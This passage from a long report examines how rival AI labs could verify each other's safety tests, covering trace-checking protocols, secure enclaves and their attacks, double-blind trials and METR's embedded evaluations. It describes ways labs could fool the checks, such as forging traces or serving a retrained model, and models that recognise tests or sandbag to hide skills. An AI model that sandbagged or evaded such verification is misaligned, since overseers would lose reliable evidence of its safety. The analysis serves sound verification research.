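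Sampling is better suited to checking which model is deployed than to verifying a test score. At the default settings, Song's system can accept a reply even if just under half of the computation is wrong, or just under half of the tokens break the rule for choosing them. Serving a cheaper model would make nearly all of the computation wrong, so the sample would reveal it. But altering only a few tokens might be enough to turn a harmful answer into a refusal, and the sample could miss them. Lowering both thresholds to 10% would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and still leave room for small changes.

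### Checking one random path

Anchuri and colleagues check even less of the computation. They treat a model as layers of artificial neurons, each of which computes a value, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function, then

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big).$$

The complete list of activations for one input is called the trace. Their protocol works as follows.

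1. When training ends, lab A publishes a commitment to the weights. It is a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets lab A later reveal one entry and prove that it was in the original list.
2. After each run, lab A sends lab B the output and a commitment to the trace.
3. Lab B sends a random number, which selects a path of neurons from the output back to the input, one per layer.
4. For every neuron on the path, lab A opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
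5. Lab B checks the equation at each neuron and accepts only if it holds throughout.

Checking a single random neuron wouldn't be enough. The traces of different models often diverge only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A full path includes the late layers and connects them to the input, which lab A can't change.

The security argument rests on an assumption called trace separation. If two models give substantially different outputs for the same input, their traces must also differ by at least a certain amount, except with some small probability $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$. If a random path misses such a difference with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$, then a lab that runs a substitute model escapes with probability at most

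$$\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}+\varepsilon_{\text{test}}.$$

No theorem guarantees that real models behave this way, so Anchuri and colleagues tested whether they do. They trained two small image classifiers, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels, and showed both 3,522 pictures of dogs. The activations differed measurably along all 176,100 paths they tried. They also compared two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the base model and the one tuned for conversation, on 25 texts. The average difference rose from about 0.013 in the earliest part of the model to 0.267 in the last. But 25 texts are too few to show that two versions would differ on every prompt, and the smallest differences leave little room for rounding errors.

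For Llama 2, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. Checking took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB.

Lab A's weights don't stay secret, however. About half of those 3.4 MB consists of weights and their openings. In a test of 1,000 prompts with one path each, lab A could reveal up to 1.7 GB of them, about an eighth of a 14 GB model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge protection later, which would slow the protocol down.

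The protocol also gives up the guarantee that a false output will be caught. The theorem covers a lab that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's trace, but a lab might instead forge a trace to fit a false output. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge one by gradually adjusting the activations of Llama 2 and failed along all of roughly 3.5 million paths, though they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. If lab A alters one neuron in a layer of $N$, a random path passes through it with probability only $1/N$.

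This limit is a serious problem for a safety score. Suppose lab A's model fails nine times per thousand prompts and can fail at most six times to pass. Lab A needs to falsify only three answers. If it could do so by altering one neuron per answer in a layer of 4,096, and lab B checked one path for each answer, lab B would have about a 0.07% chance of catching it. To deter a lab that gained $50 million by passing, the fine would have to exceed $68 billion. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered neuron in a single answer, lab B would have to check over 12,000 paths.

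The protocol is much better at detecting a wholesale swap, because lab A would have to avoid detection on every reply. But lab A might serve a lightly retrained version that differs from the tested model only on a few dangerous requests. Trace separation gives no assurance on prompts where both versions give nearly the same output.

### Two servers that check each other

Anchuri and colleagues also present a protocol for two servers that run the same model on the same input, assuming at least one server is honest. If the servers report different outputs, they commit to their traces and a referee looks for the first point where the traces differ. The referee compares the traces at the halfway point, then searches the second half if they match there and the first half if they don't. The referee repeats this until one step remains, then recomputes that step to see which server is wrong. The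 Llama 2 trace in the paper's experiments had about 50 million values, so 26 halvings would be enough.

Rivals suit this arrangement because each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The referee also needs much less power than a mediator, since it recomputes a single step and never holds the whole model. But both servers need the weights, so lab B can check lab A this way only if lab A's model is openly available or lab A hands over the weights, its most valuable secret. Two cloud companies that already host the model could be the servers instead, but they would be lab A's suppliers and might prefer not to embarrass it. If both servers gave the same false answer, no dispute would arise.

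Honest servers can also disagree because of rounding. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for repeating a model's computations despite this problem.

### Valid proofs of misleading results

Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that even with a verified model and a secure test, many important properties may remain impossible to establish because the science of evaluations is still young.

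Committing early doesn't stop lab A from training on similar prompts beforehand. The model might then refuse the requests that testers usually try but still comply with unusual ones.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, or deliberately do badly to hide a skill, which is known as sandbagging. Suppose a model gives dangerous replies to 30 of every 1,000 harmful requests in ordinary use. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts and answers all of those safely, it gives only six dangerous replies per 1,000 test prompts and stays within the limit. Every proof is still valid before and after release, because Lab A has used the same weights throughout.

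Proofs of inference could help a little. Once lab A has to prove which model produced its replies to ordinary customers, lab B can send its test prompts through an ordinary account, mixed with routine questions, and ask for the proofs afterwards. Lab A wouldn't know which requests were tests. The model might still detect them from their wording, and lab B could find out whether it had only by comparing its results with how the model responds to real users.

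### Proving that no other model exists

Even if lab A proves that the tested model produced every reply to its customers, it could still have a more dangerous model that it uses only internally, for example to write code or do research. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should cover such internal use, because a model can cause harm without being released.

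Proofs of inference can't rule out an undisclosed model. A record of a computation is enough to prove that lab A ran it, but to prove that it ran nothing else, the lab has to account for every machine that could have done so.

A proof of training has the same limit. It could support a claim about how lab A made the tested model, but it wouldn't reveal a second model trained elsewhere. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion weights. The parts of the proof that it measured took about 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on the largest model. At that rate, covering a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years, so lab A could prove only a sample of its training.

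In compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, a developer registers its AI chips and what they do, and lets a verifier check the register. The developer then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The verifier might repeat some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

Compute accounting could expose a large new model much more easily than a dangerous variant of an existing one. Suppose lab A has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations would take about 6.9 million chip-hours if each chip performed $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second. To rule out one hidden run of that size, lab A would have to account for about 97% of its chip-hours. Retraining the tested model to remove its refusals might take a thousandth as much computation as that run, or 0.003%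 of lab A's chip-hours.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier knows about all the chips. Lab A could rent more under another company's name or spread a training run over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspections, tracking chips from the factory, and limiting the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can serve a model but not train a large one together. Mauricio Baker of RAND has proposed using proofs of memory erasure to help establish what a data centre is doing. A chip that has provably overwritten its spare memory with random data has no room there for another model.

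All of this requires far more access than a joint calculation among three labs does. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, which would need no new cryptography. People have to build and use a secret model, and any of them could report it.

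## Trials of safety tests on secure hardware

When lab B tests lab A's model, MPC can hide both A's weights and B's prompts, but testing even a small language model this way could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Proofs of inference are much cheaper but reveal the prompts to lab A. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment that encrypts its memory and can sign a report of the software it runs. It can hide both secrets for little more than the price of ordinary computing. Both labs send their secrets to the enclave, which runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else. The labs have to trust a machine instead of a mediator. Several organisations have tried such tests with real models.

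### How an enclave shows what it is running

An enclave shares a processor and memory with its host computer, and encryption and similar safeguards keep the two apart, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Intel's current enclave technology is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Some Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) can extend the protection to AI models.

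In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues explain how two parties who distrust each other can use one.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
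3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. The chip signs the full list of hashes, which is the attestation.
4. The programmers publish source code that always compiles to exactly the same file, known as a reproducible build. Each lab can read the code, compile it and work out which hashes to expect.
5. Each lab checks the signature, the hashes, and a random number it supplied to make sure that the attestation is new. Only then does it send its secrets, over a connection secured with a key that the attestation names.

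Without reproducible builds, the hashes would show that the enclave runs some fixed program but not what the program does. A lab that doesn't want to compile the code itself can ask someone it trusts to do it, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Intel and AMD keep the code for the lowest layers secret, so nobody outside the chip company can check those layers this way. But they are the same for every customer, so a host can't alter them to target one lab.

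Attestation also doesn't show that a program is harmless. If the program copied lab B's prompts to lab A, the chip would still sign its hash. For the millionaires' problem, the two parties could easily check a short program that takes two numbers, announces which is larger and shuts down. The software that runs a large language model is harder to check because it is much longer and its owner may want to keep parts of it secret.

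### The first prototypes

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft, organised a trial in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used public stand-ins for the real secrets. GPT-2, a small, openly available model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology data set CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's test. Each side also provided a made-up version of its data, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the original. Both sides then reviewed and approved the program, which ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

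The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the pilot did not achieve its central goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other. The participants might have needed far longer if they had had real secrets to protect.

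Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues measured the cost of a larger test in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in an Amazon enclave without a GPU and gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The last two rows apply their figures to the cross-test of 1,000 prompts with 500 tokens each.

| | Enclave without a GPU | Ordinary processor | Ordinary GPU |
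|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Time for the cross-test | 3.1 days | 2.8 days | 41 minutes |
| Cost of the cross-test | $29 | $13 | $0.60 |

Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, but $29 is still far less than the estimated $832,000 for two-party MPC on a model of similar size. To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues had to store its weights at lower precision, which reduced its accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The rate of toxic replies hardly changed.

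Their design also lets customers check that replies come from the tested model. After the test, the enclave publishes a signed record of the score and the hashes of the model and the test. A second enclave serves the model to customers, and it shuts down if the weights don't match the record. Each reply carries a signature that links it to the tested model and its score. Customers get much the same assurance as from a proof of inference, without the slow proof, but only if the hardware is sound and lab A serves all its customers from enclaves.

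### The Gemini trials

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials in which both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls them double-blind because the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models.

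One of the evaluators was AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded to develop standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI's trial used a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel TDX enclave and one Nvidia H100. The prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed them, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other trial, with its own secret prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

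Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps.

1. The model's owner gathers its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers its prompts and the code that analyses the replies. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. As the host, it can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party requests the enclave's attestation.
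4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test.
5. Each party uploads its secrets and its code, with any confidential passages redacted.
6. Each party reviews the other's redacted code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed.

Redaction is risky because a hidden passage could contain an instruction to send the prompts out of the enclave. PySyft's developers therefore provide a tool to verify that hidden passages use only functions from an agreed list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave.

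*Double Blind Evals* doesn't report Gemini's scores, the number of prompts or how long the tests took. Its figure for computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from the trials. The true figure is probably not much higher, since *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) puts the overhead at 5–7% for ordinary use. The trials are evidence that organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave, but without the scores, outsiders can't use them to judge how safe Gemini is.

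Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trials also fell short of the full design. Gemini's software relies on so much of Google's own code that replacing it with open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or check it against the list. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because Google uses private signing keys to make them. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

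In the ideal design, a cloud company can cheat only with the chip maker's help. In AVERI's trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied the operating system and verified the attestation. The enclave protected Google well against AVERI, but AVERI still depended partly on Google's honesty. That dependence may be acceptable for a non-profit testing a willing partner's model, but a competitor would have more reason to worry.

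AVERI's staff read and assessed Gemini's output themselves. Rival labs would probably want a second model to grade the replies in secret instead. This would add very little overhead in an enclave, unlike under MPC.

Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing as the main bottleneck. Rival labs would probably take even longer over both, since they would also have to consult antitrust lawyers.

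### The host's off switch

The fairness problem returns because the host can switch off the enclave. Suppose lab A hosts the cross-test and the enclave sends the score to both labs. Lab A controls the network connection, so it can let its own copy through, block lab B's and shut the machine down. Intel's TDX is not designed to prevent this. According to Google's security review, availability is not one of TDX's objectives, because a host can always deny an enclave the resources it needs.

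The protocols that hide the last round can help here. The enclave could carry out the preparatory stage of Groce and Katz's protocol and send each lab its pieces of the true and fake scores. If lab A then blocked lab B's pieces, lab A's own pieces would reveal nothing. Once both labs have their pieces, they can finish the protocol without the enclave. As before, this works only if both labs want the answer.

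Lab A might also interrupt a test that seems to be going badly. It can't see the score, but how long the model takes to reply may reveal how often it refuses. If refusals seemed rare, lab A could switch off the enclave, blame a power cut and ask to start again with a more cautious model. The labs could count any interrupted test as a failure, although this would sometimes punish a lab for an accident. Or they could choose a host with no stake in the result, which would have no reason to interfere unless one of the labs paid it.

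### A language model as the mediator

A human mediator can judge things that are hard to define in code, such as whether a reply gives real help to someone building a weapon. A recent open-source design called "auditor in a box" puts a language model inside an enclave to make such judgements.

The two parties first write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Each step is either a short program or a prompt for a named model that both parties can download and study. The last step can be ordinary code that limits the output to a single bit, such as "pass" or "fail". Even if somebody completely misleads the model, one run can't release more than that bit, and a weekly audit would reveal at most 52 bits a year.

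To answer the comparison question, three labs could each submit the transcripts of their safety tests. The model would count every lab's failures by the same standard, and the enclave would output only whether all three stayed under the limit. No lab could then improve its result by grading itself leniently. A lab could still submit forged transcripts, so the design works best if an outside evaluator with access to the lab regularly checks that the enclave receives the real records.

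The model will sometimes raise a false alarm, so a flagged lab can appeal by submitting more evidence or proposing another question, which the model evaluates inside the enclave. The developers argue that if the alarm is false, evidence must exist to show this, and the lab has a strong incentive to produce it. This seems optimistic, since an innocent lab may not have kept the right records and a guilty one could fabricate them. To discourage repeated attempts, a public ledger records every appeal, including those that fail.

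Using a public model makes the design easier to manipulate. A lab can experiment with its own copy until it finds wording that reliably produces a "pass", then put that wording in its transcripts. A secret model would be harder to manipulate, but its maker could train it to leak information through its answers. One suggested remedy is a majority vote among five models from different companies, so that at least three companies would have to collude. The existing prototype can run example plans but isn't ready for regular use.

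### Tests that use the model's internals

Enclaves could also allow tests that go beyond a model's replies. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal computations, because its replies may not reveal everything it can do. An evaluator could read the model's activations, or change them and see how its behaviour shifts. Such methods might reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which a proof of inference can't detect. Developers are reluctant to allow this access because the same data could help someone copy the model.

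*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes running such tests in enclaves with a standard interface. The evaluator would receive agreed measurements but never the weights, and other controls would limit how much information could leave the enclave. The paper describes the enclaves as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the interface.

The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has tried a simpler version on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, report that the enclave added 33–38% to the running time. The overhead was higher than usual because the measuring tool can't copy activations while the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations. The main processor normally starts this replay with one command for each token, but with the tool it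 has to send hundreds of separate instructions over an encrypted link instead. A more selective tool could avoid much of this delay. Even a 38% overhead is negligible compared with that of MPC.

The experiment also suggests that enclaves can handle models far larger than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single GPU. The largest models need many connected machines, and Trask and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

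### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's protections since 2025, in some cases using physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reported that one such attack, TEE.fail, worked on both companies' latest enclaves and also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another, for which an attacker who already controls the server's software needs only cheap equipment and brief physical access. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it to forge attestations on Intel TDX, the type of enclave that AVERI's trial relied on. With a forged attestation, lab A could run any program, read lab B's prompts and invent the score.

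Other attacks require control of the server but no tampering with its memory hardware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two from November that let a malicious host read data inside AMD's enclaves. One of these attacks also lets the host fake the attestation. Earlier in the year, researchers found that a host could infer secrets from an Intel enclave by observing how the enclave used shared parts of the processor.

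Enclaves can also fail when the chip works as intended. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a WhatsApp system that processes users' messages in enclaves. The auditors found several vulnerabilities, which Meta has since fixed, and they warn that any input the attestation doesn't cover can become a vulnerability. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports the more general problem that attestation shows which software is running but not where. An attacker may therefore be able to show a user a genuine enclave and divert the user's data to a compromised machine.

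Chip makers generally respond to attacks by a malicious host with fixes or advice. AMD released some fixes for the November attacks in August and planned to send others to server makers by December. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announces fixes for a separate flaw that a malicious host could exploit. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel recommends that programmers write software whose use of memory doesn't depend on secrets.

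Chipmakers usually respond differently to physical attacks, which they consider out of scope. Intel repeats this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD declines to provide a fix for the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD offers protection against one physical attack as an extra precaution.

This policy is reasonable for a customer who rents computers from a large cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect. It is much less reassuring if the host is a rival AI lab with its own data centre, because the rival is the kind of attacker that the chip makers exclude.

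### Whether rival labs would trust the machine

Labs that replace a mediator with an enclave have to trust the chip makers, the host, whoever verifies the attestation and whoever reviewed the software. If a chip maker leaked its certification keys, for example, an attacker could make a fake enclave look genuine.

Some of these companies also compete with AI labs. Google runs a cloud business, designs AI chips and develops Gemini. Amazon also develops AI models, and it supplies both the cloud and the enclave hardware that Schnabl and colleagues used, so it wouldn't need another company's help to cheat. Two labs could avoid the worst conflicts of interest by renting an enclave from a cloud company that doesn't compete with either of them, though few large cloud companies stay out of AI altogether.

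The choice of host also determines which secrets are most at risk. If lab A hosts the test, its weights stay in its own data centre, but lab B's prompts could leak. If lab B hosts it, lab A's weights could leak. Lab B can replace leaked prompts, but lab A can't take back a stolen model, so lab A will probably insist on hosting the test or using a neutral site. Lab B might accept this for ordinary prompts that it plans to replace soon, but it should be much more careful with prompts that contain dangerous knowledge about weapons. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be particularly important for cybersecurity and government evaluations, but a leak could do the most damage in those evaluations.

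Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, which makes a false score less likely but a leak of secrets more likely. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of two enclaves, and the labs accept a score only if both enclaves report it. The chance of a false score falls to 1%, but the chance of a leak rises to 19%, because each enclave holds a full copy of the secrets. The labs could instead split every secret between the two enclaves and run MPC between them. An attacker would then have to break both enclaves to steal any secret, but the test would again carry MPC's computational overhead.

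AI companies have their own reasons to improve this technology, including protecting their models from theft. Anthropic has published a design for running models in enclaves, written with the security company Irregular. According to Irregular, a RAND report strongly recommends such protection for models that need the two highest levels of security against theft. But a lab that protects its own model this way also has guards, locked buildings and vetted staff, whereas in a rival's data centre it would have to rely on the enclave alone.

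Rivals who trust neither the host nor the chip maker would need different hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes giving each AI chip a second processor with an open design that anyone could audit. Both would be sealed in an enclosure that erases their keys if somebody tampers with it. The proposal is mainly for governments, who would also have to monitor how the devices are made. Its designers believe some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

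## What AI companies have done: cross-tests, embedded evaluators and a standards body

Apart from the enclave trials, AI companies have tested each other's models through ordinary customer interfaces, let outside evaluators into their offices and made public promises. None of this required MPC, but it gives some evidence of what the companies want from a safety test. The theorems about rational parties rest on assumptions about those preferences.

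### The 2025 cross-test

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results simultaneously in August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between labs. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that these would not interfere with the tests.

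This was a cross-test without cryptography. Anthropic kept its weights, but OpenAI had to send it every prompt. OpenAI's main findings were:

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more |
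| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Opus 4 in most respects, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs.

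The cross-tests relied heavily on trust. OpenAI had no proof that it was testing the same Claude models that other customers used, and Anthropic presumably knew which account the tests came from, since it had relaxed its safeguards for those tests. Readers had to trust each company's grading and the scores it reported for its own models.

OpenAI also reported two problems that would be harder to notice in a secret test. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. If the labs had run that test under MPC and released only the score, nobody could have read the replies and found the mistakes. In another test, OpenAI reused prompts that people had developed by attacking particular models, and warned that other models might have weaknesses those prompts don't reach. Lab B's secret test may therefore be unfair to one lab's model even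 if everyone is honest.

In Halpern and Teague's model, each player prefers that as few others as possible learn the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic instead published their results, including some that favoured the other company. For results like these, the labs may not need a protocol that hides which round is last, because neither gains much by learning the answer alone. But the stakes were low, since the tested models were already on sale and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 a few weeks before it published the results.

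### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has done something closer to a mediator's job. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The four rivals let METR see information that they wouldn't show each other. METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, gave each company a private report and published a joint one.

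Anthropic later gave METR much more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down AI development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators therefore examine the unpublished information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

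EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported tests of unreleased models by outside teams, who use their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or help with cyberattacks.

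Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic, which shows how that company's terms work in practice. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

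METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, which is valuable because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

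A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and refused to provide the unredacted report, even to the committee. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

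### Leads that a fixed function would miss

An MPC protocol computes the function that the parties agreed on and nothing else. A person can notice that they chose the wrong function.

METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report from February. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and had cited a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, some of which came from its own tests. A protocol that added up the survey answers would have included the missing answer as a "no" without detecting the error.

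A yes-or-no answer also hides how close a result is to the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report from August stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 using one of the company's indicators. If the labs had agreed to compute only whether that indicator was below 2, the protocol would have returned a reassuring "yes". A human reader learned how close the figure was and how unsure the company was about it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

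The labs would also have to agree on a formula beforehand. Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems' improvement of their own successors. If lawmakers set it at twice the earlier rate of progress, whoever chose the formula could decide whether Anthropic had broken the limit. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR could publish the whole range and explain which assumptions it found most convincing.

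People can also look for problems that nobody has asked about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Interviewers can ask an employee what worries them most, then request the relevant records. A language model acting as an auditor inside an enclave would have some of this flexibility when reading documents, but the parties must fix every step of its plan in advance.

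Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic problem that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. The most important question is whether a model might try to escape human control, and there are no settled methods for measuring this. Until there are, labs can't answer that question by computing scores together. Cotra's argument also counts against human evaluators, because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements whose basis is hidden.

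### Dependence, leaks and cancelled checks

In the theory, a mediator has no interests, forgets its inputs and can't be dismissed halfway through. Human evaluators differ on all these points.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

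METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies provide it with access and free use of their models. An unpaid evaluator still needs that access, so it has a reason to avoid offending the company. METR acknowledged in its November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined. A colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

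None of this shows that METR softened its findings. It publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and reported the awkward facts about itself. Gyges's objection is stronger as a warning about the arrangement than as a criticism of METR, since a less scrupulous evaluator with the same access might say less.

Limited access has already kept METR from finishing one check, of how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. An enclave's host can likewise end a check by switching the enclave off. Labs could agree to treat a cancelled check as a failed one, but METR can't impose that rule on the company that lets it in. Rival labs might be able to impose it. If labs B and C chose lab A's evaluator and paid for its work, lab A couldn't replace it with a friendlier one without breaking an agreement with both.

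Leaks are a risk because evaluators hold secrets from several companies. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

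METR's precautions include six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name (METR, 2026). Such rules limit how much one careless or dishonest person can reveal. But an evaluator who has learned how lab A trains its models still knows it when visiting lab B. MPC and enclaves are better in this respect because they can release only a score, without revealing the rest of the information to anyone.

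### The White House accord and a standards body

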